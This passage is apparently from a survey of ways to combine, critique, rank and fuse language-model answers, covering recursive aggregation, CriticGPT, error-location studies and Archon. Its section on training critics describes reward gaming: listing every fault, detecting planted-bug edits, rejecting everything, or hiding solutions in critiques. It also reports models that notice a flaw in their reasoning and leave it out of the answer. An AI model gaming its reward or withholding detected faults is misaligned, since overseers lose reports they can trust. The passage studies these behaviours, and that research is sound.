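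In the paper's worked example, the problem is to find the sum of the divisors of 9! that end in 1. The fused solution factorises 9! with the second candidate's formula, uses the fourth's observation that no even number ends in 1, and lists the remaining cases in a new table to reach the correct answer, 103. The fourth candidate had already narrowed the search to the same divisors, so the example is also consistent with a fuser that mainly followed the best candidate and tidied it up.

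Venkatraman and colleagues also ran the method with Gemini 3 Flash on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a test of inferring abstract rules from a few examples. The score rose from 37.8% to 59.3%, exceeding Gemini 3 Deep Think's score at about a tenth of the cost. Users cannot see the model's full reasoning, so the fuser worked from summaries of it.

### Population, subset size and steps

The largest improvement came from increasing K from 1, where the model revises one answer at a time, to 2. Beyond K = 3, the gains were small on most tasks, possibly because the model used long prompts less well. More steps helped on almost all tasks. The main exception was a set of pattern-recognition puzzles, where accuracy fell after the fifth step.

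N has a less direct effect. A larger population starts with higher coverage, so the fuser has more to find. Over the steps, the average member's accuracy rises towards the population's coverage. The two converge faster in a small population, because a good solution takes fewer steps to spread. Coverage stayed roughly level on the mathematics contests but fell by 6% to 8% on LiveCodeBench, because some correct programs were permanently lost.

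The variety of the solutions' text followed the same pattern. The average distance between their vector representations jumped after the first fusion and then declined, faster when K was larger. Venkatraman and colleagues conclude that N limits how good the final answers can get, while K and T determine how quickly the population reaches that limit. A smaller N therefore suits a developer with time for only a few steps. In their tests, raising N to 32 slightly lowered accuracy on AIME and the puzzle games.

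### Rare errors and early agreement

The decline can be larger. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) ran the method with GPT-OSS-20B on 131 LiveCodeBench problems. Raising N from 8 to 128 lowered final accuracy by six points and used about 16 times as much computation.

On one problem, the model had to write a complete program, but 5.8% of its first 128 responses tried to call a testing tool that wasn't available, and these always failed. The model copied this behaviour in later fusions, and by the last population 40% of responses did it. At a rate of 5.8%, a population of eight would contain such a response only 38% of the time, while a population of 128 almost always would. A larger population therefore contains more rare errors as well as more rare successes.

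Filtering before drawing the subsets fixed this. After each step, the model scored the candidates in random groups of four, repeated this with new groups, and averaged each candidate's scores. Only the top half could enter the next subsets. On that one problem, the tool calls nearly disappeared and accuracy rose from 40% to 87%. Across the benchmark, accuracy now increased with N instead of falling, and Buvanesh and colleagues reported an 11-point improvement on coding. This is the best direct evidence here for filtering. The filter is mild, since a correct candidate survives unless the model scores it in the bottom half, and random drawing preserves some variety among the survivors.

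More judging doesn't make a filter safe. Let p be the chance that the judge scores a particular wrong candidate at least as high as a particular correct one. Then

p = p² + p(1 − p),

where the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Averaging more scores makes the verdict more consistent, which shrinks the variance. It doesn't help with pairs that the judge consistently gets the wrong way round. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that such bias would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error as the amount of judging grows. A strict filter would discard those same correct candidates every time.

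With random subsets, though, the population may converge too soon. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) looked for "attractors", small sets of answers that a repeated procedure rarely leaves after reaching them. With GPT-OSS-120B and a population of 12, Recursive Self-Aggregation reached one within four populations in 73% to 89% of runs, depending on the benchmark. This is harmless if the answers are correct, but otherwise further steps are wasted.

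To keep runs from settling early, they assigned each call at random to GPT-OSS-120B or one of two weaker models. The share of runs that settled early fell to between 50% and 68%, and the populations produced correct answers to more problems. But final accuracy fell, because the weaker models also led the populations away from correct answers. The populations produced correct answers to the most problems when GPT-OSS-120B handled about five calls in six, while final accuracy was highest when it handled all of them.

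Mixing models early and then phasing out the weaker ones raised final accuracy over the strong model alone by 2.2 points on 400 olympiad questions and 2.3 points on puzzle games, at a lower cost. This result helps reconcile the studies of mixing. Variety is useful before the system has found a correct answer, but weak models do the most damage near the end, when the system may lose a correct answer it has already found.

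### Training one model to solve and to fuse

Reinforcement learning that makes a model better at solving problems can make it worse at fusing candidate solutions. The usual training prompt contains only the problem, so training never rewards the model for using other solutions well, and a prompt full of candidates is unlike the prompts it was trained on.

Venkatraman and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 16,000 mathematics problems and 12,000 puzzles, then ran Recursive Self-Aggregation with the trained model. On four of five benchmarks, it did worse than the original model did under the same procedure.

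The correction changes only the training data. Half the prompts contain the problem alone, and the other half also contain four candidates written by the original model. If r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one on a mathematics problem, training in effect maximises

½ E[r | problem] + ½ E[r | problem and four candidates].

Training therefore covers both writing the first population and improving the later ones. The resulting model beat the conventionally trained model on all five benchmarks and the original model on all but AIME 2025. It improved markedly on LiveCodeBench, although the training data contained no programming problems.

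AggLM, the fuser from *The Majority is not always right*, was trained on similar prompts, but its training also controlled how many pools had a wrong majority. Venkatraman and colleagues didn't select candidates this way. Their training rewards each fusion separately, so a model isn't rewarded for a flawed solution that would help the next step, or for keeping the population varied. They suggest training on the whole sequence of steps instead.

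## What a critic finds and what it misses

A ranker can keep a bad candidate out of the fusion prompt, but its score doesn't show which part of the candidate is wrong. A critic writes down which part is wrong and why, so that a fuser, a reviser or a human reader can act on it.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to review code. A user wanted a Python function that opens files only inside the directory /safedir. ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT's critique quoted the check, explained that a directory with a similar name would also pass, and recommended a function that compares the directories properly. A low score might have lowered the program's rank, but a programmer would still have had to find the flaw.

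The objection is also much easier to check than the whole program. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim with enough evidence, such as a counterexample or a failing test, for a verifier with limited time to judge it. The claim may be that the answer is wrong, that the question is ambiguous or contradictory, or that the answer omits too much to be checked.

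### Four abilities

A full critique followed by a correction involves four abilities. Here they are for the wrong answer to the shirt question, $48:

| Ability | On the shirt question |
|---|---|
| Noticing | $48 is wrong |
| Locating | The error is in the step "20% of $40 is $8" |
| Explaining | The discount was 20% of the original price, not of the sale price |
| Repairing | 0.8x = 40, so the original price was $50 |

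A model can have the ability to detect errors without the ability to correct them, or the reverse. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested three older models on their own wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Claude 3 Haiku called only 10% of its wrong solutions incorrect, but fixed 29% when asked to check and correct them. GPT-3.5 called 82% incorrect and fixed 27%. A model asked for a correction can solve the problem again, and may succeed without finding the original error. The 82% is also weak evidence of GPT-3.5's judgement, because every solution in the test was wrong and a model that called every solution incorrect would have scored 100%.

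Other studies found that models can fix an error without correctly identifying it. In *RepoDebug* (2025), models sometimes named the wrong line or the wrong type of bug and still fixed the code. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that recovered from errors planted in their reasoning without mentioning them.

A model can also locate an error without being able to distinguish the faulty text from a correct version. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without. The most common failure was to report an error in both. In about 70% of those failures on one of the datasets, the model had cited the faulty sentence in the faulty note. Perhaps it had picked out the sentence most likely to contain an error without determining whether the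 sentence contained one.

### The 2023 error-location experiment

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding errors and correcting them separately. They had PaLM 2 write step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic and completing sequences of brackets. The dataset records the first faulty step in each of 2,186 solutions. For four of the tasks, at least three people marked every solution and almost always agreed. For the bracket task, a program did most of the marking.

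The researchers then asked five models to name the first faulty step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, scoring 52.9% when it answered yes or no for each step separately. It scored 39.8% when it read the whole solution and answered once, and 43.4% when it wrote out its reasoning about each step. Checking every step gives a model more chances to raise a false alarm, and the models were less accurate on solutions with no errors when they did so.

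To test repair, the researchers gave PaLM 2 the true location of its first error. They kept the steps before the error, resampled the faulty step up to eight times until its text changed, and had PaLM 2 continue from there. As a control, they did the same from a randomly chosen step. In the table, the fix rate is the share of wrong answers that became right, and the break rate is the share of right answers that became wrong.

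| Task | Fix rate, true location | Break rate, true location | Fix rate, random location | Break rate, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.1% | 11.8% | 15.6% |
| Shuffled objects | 43.9% | 6.7% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 11.4% | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 0% | 10.6% | 8.9% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 15.9% |

Giving PaLM 2 the true location of the mistake clearly helped, but most wrong answers stayed wrong, so the paper's title somewhat overstates the model's ability to correct them. PaLM 2 also received no critique, and the location only determined where it restarted. The break rates are rough because most tasks had just 45 right answers.

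As with a judge that overrules a majority vote, the overall effect depends on how many answers were right to begin with. With fix rate f, break rate b and starting accuracy a, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)f − ab,

which is positive only if a is below f/(f + b). For shuffled objects that limit is about 87%. A model that started at 50% would rise to 68.6%, while one that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%.

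The error location doesn't have to be right every time. When Tyen and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the locations, the gains still exceeded the losses on most tasks if 60% to 70% were correct. They also trained a small classifier on four tasks at a time and tested it on the fifth. It located errors better than the much larger PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but its best score was only 37.7%.

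Pointing a model to the wrong location can make it fix fewer errors. When Li gave models the locations they had named themselves, the fix rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 29.1% to 12.8% for Claude 3 Haiku. DeepSeek-Chat's fixes rose from five to eight, but it had made only 30 errors. A common mistake is naming a step that is too late. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models placed errors later than stronger reference models did. A reviser that keeps everything before the named step would then keep the real error.

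### Newer models, harder problems

Models that reason at length before answering do much better on the same dataset. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, report these accuracies for locating the first error:

| Task | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35.0% | 2.8% | 50.8% | 64.3% |
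| Shuffled objects | 62.3% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 92.0% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 57.2% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| Arithmetic | 44.0% | 76.0% | 76.4% | 91.0% |
| Brackets | 17.1% | 15.2% | 38.1% | 88.7% |

The GPT-4 column appears to show scores from reading each solution as a whole. GPT-4's best result on shuffled objects, 90.7% in 2023, came from reasoning about each step, and o3 barely improved on it. On the other four tasks, o3 beat GPT-4's best result by a wide margin.

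Such models also correct themselves while they reason. Von Recum and colleagues interrupted correct reasoning by nine open models and inserted wrong steps, invented mathematical facts or irrelevant text. The models usually still reached the right answer, though sometimes with more than three times as much reasoning. Every model could already solve all the problems, so recovery was easier than it would be on problems near a model's limit.

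Olympiad problems are a harder test. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on right items and on wrong ones, so a critic that approves everything scores 50%.

| Critic | Is the solution right? | Is each step right? | Where is the first error? |
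|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7% | 86.5% | 70.6% |
| o4-mini | 83.9% | 74.9% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 83.4% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.0% | 54.3% | 49.4% |

GPT-5 was 19 points better at judging a whole solution than at finding its first error. Gemini and Llama have similar scores in the last column, but their other reported scores imply that Gemini was right about half the time on both faulty and faultless solutions, while Llama approved nearly everything and located almost no errors. GPT-5 also had difficulty checking explanations of visual puzzles, finding the first wrong step only 52.6% of the time in *PRISM-Bench* (2025).

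Explaining an error is harder than rejecting the answer. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark 888 model-written proofs in university mathematics. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it also located and explained the error in agreement with the experts' notes for only 55.1% of the invalid proofs. So about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete diagnosis, which could lead a reviser to change the wrong part of the proof. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones.

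The form of the help also matters. *MMErroR* (2026) gave vision-language models 200 flawed chains of reasoning. Seeing the reasoning barely improved their answers, marking the faulty step helped a little, and naming the type of error helped most. A reference solution may be less useful for finding errors than one might expect. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B struggled to locate a student's first error even when given the correct solution. They did much better with a corrected version of the student's own solution, probably because its steps lined up with the student's.

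### Helping human reviewers

OpenAI began its work on critics out of concern that people who can't spot the flaws in a model's answers will, during training, reward answers that only look good. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether a critic could help. Their models summarised one aspect of a text and wrote critiques of such summaries. One summary of a story set in the video game Minecraft described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned the game.

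Reviewers looked for flaws either alone or with eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. They found flaws in 54% of model-written summaries without help and 78% with it, in roughly the same time.

More complaints don't necessarily mean better reviewing, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries with a deliberate flaw. Reviewers found that flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with the critic's help. The summaries' writers judged 73% of the unaided complaints valid, and 71% of those made with help. Valid complaints rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39. The critic helped people find more real faults without making a typical complaint much less reliable, although the judges had written the summaries themselves.

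Two years later, CriticGPT applied the idea to code. It writes critiques as comments attached to quoted passages. Reviewers preferred these to human-written critiques in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also caught many more planted bugs than paid contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues think skilled specialists could beat it, and that the contractors missed bugs mainly because they wrote fewer comments.

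CriticGPT reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. Contractors who started from its comments often deleted some but seldom added their own. Their reviews were more comprehensive than those of unaided contractors, and had fewer nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's alone.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, second reviewers who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second reviewers without critiques. Most of these tasks did not involve code, so CriticGPT's skill carried over beyond code to some extent. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, and a confident critique may have swayed some reviewers.

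In at least some settings, newer critics still miss errors more often than they object to correct answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, for one pairing of Gemini models on 120 questions, the critic endorsed a wrong answer in 8.3% of all cases and objected to a right one in 0.8%. Since 37.5% of the answers were wrong, the critic endorsed more than a fifth of the wrong ones.

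A critic may also notice a fault without reporting it. In *RPCBench* (2026), which tests models on recommendation requests with false premises, seven models with reasoning enabled left the problem out of their final answer in 27% of the cases where they had detected it in their reasoning. Saunders and colleagues found a related gap on summaries. Their models were better at recognising that an answer was poor than at naming a serious flaw in it, and larger models did not close the gap. The models may have detected flaws that they couldn't describe. They may also have recognised the style of weaker human writers, which would predict a poor summary without identifying a particular flaw.

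### Training a critic, and gaming the reward

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate critiques written by people. A critic trained this way has little to exploit, but it is unlikely to learn to find faults that people miss.

Planting errors is one way around this problem, because the trainer then knows what the critic should find. To train CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They tested the bugs against an existing critic and aimed for ones that it missed at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Without the planted bugs, the contractors agreed less about which critiques were better,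 and the resulting critics were much worse.

A critic rewarded only for mentioning the planted bug could score well by listing every possible fault. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also reported more false ones. They told contractors to prefer accurate and concise critiques, but a reward based on human ratings can still favour a plausible objection that is hard to check. Planted bugs also differ from natural ones, so a critic could learn to spot signs of editing.

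CriticGPT controls the length of its reviews after training, with a search over 28 possible critiques. It picks the one with the highest

reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages,

where a larger λ gives longer reviews that catch more bugs and make more false claims.

A critic rewarded only for its verdict can be right for the wrong reason, and if most of the training examples are faulty, it can do well by rejecting everything. Kong and colleagues tried to prevent both when they trained a proof checker on about 2,000 expert annotations. They added about 1,200 repaired proofs as valid examples, and had another model compare the checker's explanations with the experts' before giving the reward. The checker reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight readings find it correct. If the readings are independent and each has a 30% chance of catching a certain flaw, at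 least one will catch it 94% of the time. But if each has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a valid proof, the checker will accept that proof only 66% of the time.

Another approach rewards a critique when it leads to a better revision. The obvious measure, the accuracy of the revised answer, would credit the critic even if the reviser ignored the critique and solved the problem again. A fairer reward subtracts what the reviser achieves without it:

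P(revision correct | question, answer, critique) − P(revision correct | question, answer).

A critic could still game this by solving the problem itself and putting the solution in the critique. It wouldn't learn to find faults that way, though that may be fine for a system that only needs the right answer. If all the training answers were wrong, the critic could also learn to object every time, which would cause correct answers to be changed to wrong ones when it is used.

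### Revising with and without a critique

The best-known use of critique to make training data is Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model first answers a request designed to draw out a harmful reply. It then criticises its answer according to a written principle, such as avoiding help with illegal acts, and rewrites the answer to address the criticism. After several such passes, each with a randomly chosen principle, the developers fine-tune a model on the revisions, using the critiques only to produce them. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) traces later self-critique methods to this work.

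Bai and colleagues also had models rewrite their answers directly, with no written critique. Writing a critique first made small models' revisions less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large models, whose critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. The researchers kept the critique step because it makes the reasons for a revision easier to inspect.

Saunders and colleagues got a similarly mixed result with summaries. Revisions guided by a critique beat direct revisions only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Writing eight direct revisions and keeping the best may have worked even better.

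In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) tested a separate critic stage on mathematics. Their system samples eight solutions, puts each through four rounds of continuing, criticising and correcting, and then takes a majority vote. The table shows accuracy with and without the critic.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without | With | Qwen2.5-1.5B, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
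| MATH | 80.4% | 81.6% | 55.6% | 58.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 44.9% | 47.2% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| AMC | 65.0% | 67.5% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 6.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

For the larger model, the critic added 2.5 points on AMC and 2.3 on OlympiadBench. AMC scores move in steps of 2.5 points, so that gain probably comes from a single question. The critic raises the number of model calls per question from 72 to 104, and the researchers didn't test giving the extra calls to the other stages instead. The scores all rose, but that doesn't show that writing a critique is the best use of the computation.

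In the paper's worked example, a geometry problem with the answer 28°, the critic objected to a solution that already gave 28° and proposed the equation 124° + x + 90° = 180°, which would make x negative. The corrector did not use the equation and wrote a new solution that also ended in 28°. This solution treats the wrong pair of angles in an isosceles triangle as equal, though Bilal and colleagues call its derivation valid and the critique pivotal. The next critique found no error in the reasoning that repeated this mistake.

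## Combining critics, rankers and fusers in layers

A critique helps only if a later call, such as a ranker or a fuser, uses it. Archon (ICML 2025) is the fullest test of such combinations. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured its parts separately and together, then used a search program to find good arrangements.

### One question through the layers

An Archon design is a stack of layers. Each layer receives the question and a list of texts, and passes a list of texts to the next.

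The first layer must consist of generators, which cannot appear in later layers. A critic must come before a ranker or fuser that can use its critique. Each layer must contain only one kind of component, and only generator and fuser layers can contain several models.

The paper's example design has ten generators, a critic, a ranker, six fusers, a verifier and a final fuser. We can trace how it would handle a question from elsewhere in the paper. Alice and Bob repeatedly roll two dice together and note each total. Alice wins when two 7s come up in a row, and Bob wins when an 8 is followed immediately by a 7. Who is more likely to win?

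Alice is the tempting answer, because a 7 is more likely than an 8 (6/36 against 5/36). In fact Bob wins 35 games out of 66, or about 53%. In the sequence 8, 7, 7, the game ends in Bob's favour before Alice gets her second 7. Here is an invented run:

| Layer | Calls | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Ten generators | 10 | Eight answers compare the two probabilities and name Alice; two work through the game roll by roll and name Bob |
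| Critic | 1 | Notes on all ten, including that eight overlook the sequence 8, 7, 7 |
| Ranker | 1 | The best five, with the two that name Bob on top |
| Six fusers | 6 | Six new answers, five of which name Bob |
| Verifier | 12 | The five answers that name Bob |
| Final fuser | 1 | One answer, Bob, with the full calculation |

That makes 31 calls. A majority vote over the first ten answers would have returned Alice. But the later layers help here only because the critic noticed the overlooked sequence. If it had praised the common calculation, the ranker would probably have put those answers first, and the correct answer might have been lost.

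The verifier uses two calls per answer. In the first, it must explain why the answer is accurate and complete, and in the second, it gives the verdict. This may favour fluent wrong answers, since the verifier has to argue for each answer before judging it.

### What each part adds

In one set of tests, Saad-Falcon and colleagues drew ten samples per question from GPT-4o and added the components in different combinations. MixEval contains 2,000 questions with an answer key, and CodeContests contains competitive programming problems. The MT-Bench figures are win rates from a model grader.

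| Components after the generator | MT-Bench | MixEval | MATH | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one sample) | 44.2% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 17.9% |
| Ranker | 47.6% | 81.6% | 77.3% | 17.9% |
| Fuser | 53.7% | 82.0% | 81.0% | 16.0% |
| Critic and fuser | 56.1% | 82.0% | 82.3% | 18.9% |
| Ranker and fuser | 58.0% | 82.0% | 82.1% | 18.0% |
| Critic, ranker and fuser | 60.0% | 88.5% | 87.0% | 18.5% |
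| Unit tests | 46.8% | 80.7% | 78.9% | 24.0% |
| Unit tests and fuser | 56.5% | 81.7% | 84.3% | 25.4% |

On MATH, the ranker alone scored 77.3%, compared with 82.1% for a single sample. Choosing at random among the ten samples would also give about 82.1%, so the ranker picked wrong solutions more often than random choice would. The prompt may be part of the reason. The ranker was told to order the candidates by "relevance to the instruction" without any explanation, but a wrong solution can be just as relevant as a right one.

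A critic can make up for this because it writes out the reasoning that the ranker's prompt forbids. Its critiques help the ranker discard flawed solutions and give the fuser a shorter list with the remaining faults marked. The ranker may keep the wrong solutions if it has no critiques, and the fuser has to handle all ten solutions and their critiques at once if there is no ranker. This would explain why neither the ranker and fuser nor the critic and fuser did much better than a single sample on MATH, while all three together gained 4.9 points.

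The table can't confirm this explanation, since it has no row for a critic and a ranker without a fuser. It also lacks a majority vote over the ten samples, the obvious baseline for mathematics. But the same pattern appeared on MATH with three other models, except that fusing alone slightly helped Claude 3 Haiku:

| Model | One sample | Ranker | Fuser | Critic, ranker and fuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
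| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 77.3% | 81.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.3% | 66.2% | 70.5% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.5% | 80.2% | 81.8% | 85.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 74.3% | 71.8% | 75.1% | 80.5% |

The evaluation used only 200 MATH problems, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain is about four problems. The agreement between models is more convincing than any single model's result.

The pattern was different for ten small open models of about 7 billion parameters each. Ranking raised the MT-Bench win rate from 15.7% for the best single model to 22.4%, but fusing lowered it to 14.3%, and adding a critic before the fuser lowered it to 10.5%. The order was the same on the other four benchmarks in that test. A critic's wrong notes can evidently mislead the fuser.

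The paper's main text and appendix report different sizes for these effects. The main text reports a gain of 11.5 points from adding a critic to a ten-model ensemble and fuser, while the appendix reports 3.1. The ranker's improvement over a random choice on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard-Auto is 10.8% in the main text and 3.8% in the appendix. The tables are closer to the smaller figures. With GPT-4o, adding a critic to the fuser raised scores by an average of 1.8 points over seven benchmarks. The ranker alone scored 3.4 points higher than a single sample on MT-Bench and 2.6 points lower on Arena-Hard-Auto.

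### Unit tests that a model writes and marks

On CodeContests, the critic, ranker and fuser together added only 0.6 points, or about one problem in 140. Unit tests raised the score from 17.9% to 24.0%, and adding a fuser brought it to 25.4%.

Archon's unit tests are sentences, unlike unit tests in software, which are normally small programs that run the code and check the result. One model call writes five to ten statements that a good answer should satisfy, and another reads a candidate and marks each statement as passed or failed. For a travel article about Hawaii, one statement is that the text mentions at least two cultural experiences specific to Hawaii. Archon doesn't run any code, even on programming problems.

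A list like this makes the judge check specific requirements, which probably helps with programming problems, where a solution fails if it misses one condition. But the list can omit the requirement that matters most. The paper prints five tests for the dice question, which check that the response states both winning conditions, explains the probability of each sequence, and concludes who is more likely to win. A response that gives the common wrong answer, Alice, could pass all five.

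Unit tests alone lowered GPT-4o's score by 3.2 points on MATH and by 6.9 points on Arena-Hard-Auto. They seem to help programming more when the pool of candidates is larger, but the paper's figures for this are inconsistent. One passage reports a rise from 17.9% to 29.3%, and another reports a rise from 40 to 58 problems out of 140.

### Ranking first, then fusing the top five

Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared fusing the top few candidates with fusing all of them, which LLM-Blender did not do. They had ten open models, each with at least 70 billion parameters, write one answer apiece, and used Qwen2 72B to rank and fuse the answers.

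Fusing all ten answers scored 5.2 points higher on average than the best single model. Ranking the answers first and fusing only the top five scored 7.3 points higher than that model and 3.6 points higher than oracle selection of a single answer. If these averages cover the same benchmarks, oracle selection scored 3.7 points higher than the best single model, so fusing all ten answers also beat oracle selection.

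The filter helped, but fusion accounted for most of the gain. The plots comparing these methods cover MT-Bench and Arena-Hard-Auto. A model grades the answers on both benchmarks, so its biases could explain some of the lead.

### Searching 9,576 designs

The best arrangement differed between tasks, so Archon searches for one automatically. A design can have one to ten generator models, one to five samples from each, and up to four fusion layers with different numbers of fusers. It can also include either a verifier or unit tests before the last fuser. This gives 18,750 combinations. Removing those that don't work, such as designs with more candidates than a fuser can read, leaves 9,576.

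The search uses Bayesian optimisation. It first tests about 230 random designs, then fits a statistical model that predicts the score of every untested design and the uncertainty of each prediction. The next design to test is the one with the largest expected improvement,

E[max(0, f(x) − f(x⁺))],

where x⁺ is the best design so far and f is the benchmark score minus a penalty for computation. The result updates the statistical model, and the process repeats.

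When designs could use up to 50 calls, this search method found the best one for MT-Bench after 589 tests, while changing one setting at a time took 4,895. With a limit of ten calls there are far fewer designs, and the advantage was smaller: this method took 254 tests and changing one setting at a time took 343.

The researchers ran the search on a fifth of each benchmark and reported scores on the rest. This prevents the search from inflating the reported scores, but it makes the choice of design noisy. MT-Bench has 80 questions, so they compared hundreds of designs on just 16, and the winner probably came first partly by luck.

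The best general design began with ten models, then used fusion layers of eight, six and four models and a final fuser, with critics and rankers in between. The designs for mathematics quickly narrowed a broad set of candidates, while those for programming repeatedly criticised and rewrote a single solution. Adding fusion layers without critics or rankers soon stopped helping.

### What a fair comparison requires

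Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Archon beat leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, by an average of 15.1%. Its designs also used far more computation per question than a single call:

| System | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 95 | 549 |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 19 | 25,109 | 17,422 |
| Archon, one design for all tasks | 35 | 50,427 | 30,461 |
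| Archon, a design for each task | 39 | 58,250 | 36,114 |

The general design wrote about 55 times as many tokens as GPT-4o and read about 530 times as many. According to the paper's text, the extra cost is about five times that of a single call, but its price table shows about eight times GPT-4o's cost on MT-Bench. Token counts are a safer guide than prices, since prices change and the designs mix cheap and expensive models.

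Layers may not help when the budget for model calls is small. When the search could use only ten calls to open models, the best design scored 52.5% on MT-Bench, compared with 55.0% for a single call. The best design scored 65.3% with 20 calls and 71.6% with 50.

A comparison can test either a method of choosing and combining answers or a whole system, and Hariri and colleagues recommend keeping the two tests separate. A test of the method should give every ranker or fuser the same stored candidates, so that luck in sampling can't favour one of them. A test of the system should have each pipeline generate its own candidates within the same total budget, which must include the judge's calls, any calls that decide when to stop, and text that the system later discards.

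*BOSS* (2026) applies a strict version of this rule. It counts the prompt and output tokens of every call, and generation and selection share one token budget. At each step, the system can return its current answer, generate another candidate, or use the remaining tokens to compare answers. Every call has a maximum length, so the system can check in advance that it will stay within the budget. Counting prompt tokens is especially important for fusers because their prompts are long.

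A layered system that writes 30,000 tokens should also be compared with the best single model given 30,000 tokens, whether for longer reasoning or for voting over several samples. Archon's tests partly meet this standard. At equal budgets, fusing answers from eight open models generally beat repeated sampling from the best of them, and Archon scored 12.4% higher than earlier systems that also combine many calls. But its main comparison with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives those models a single call each.

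### Equal budgets on reasoning models

Archon's models are now obsolete, and newer ones can use a lot of compute within a single answer. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one reasoning model and five multi-call designs the same number of thinking tokens. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, which require several linked facts. In the debate design, which resembles a critic and a fuser, two copies of the model answered and criticised each other, then another call wrote the final answer. In the ensemble design, several copies answered and a judge picked one of the answers.

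The table averages two datasets and four models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families.

| Design | 100 thinking tokens | 500 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| Plan, then solve in steps | 36.4% | 37.6% |
| Ensemble with a judge | 28.0% | 31.0% |

At every budget above 100 tokens, the single call was the best design or statistically tied with the best. Splitting the budget probably explains much of the ensemble's poor result. If five copies share 500 tokens, each has only 100 to reason with, and the judge then chooses among five briefly reasoned answers.

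There were exceptions, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES at 500 tokens, where debate scored 66.0% and the single call 60.0%. But a single Gemini call tends to produce much less visible thinking than its budget allows, and several calls produce more in total, so the budgets may not have been equal in practice.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical argument for the single call. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything available to a single model, and M the messages passed between calls. The messages are derived from C, so they can't contain more information about the answer:

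I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures shared information. An ideal reader of C would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of M. Real models are not ideal readers, and Tran and Kiela accept that splitting the work can help when a model uses a long or noisy context badly. The inequality also ignores the effort of working out an answer. A mathematics problem already contains all the information that determines its solution, but a model can still fail to find it. Nor does the argument settle the case for combining different models, since one may know facts that another doesn't.

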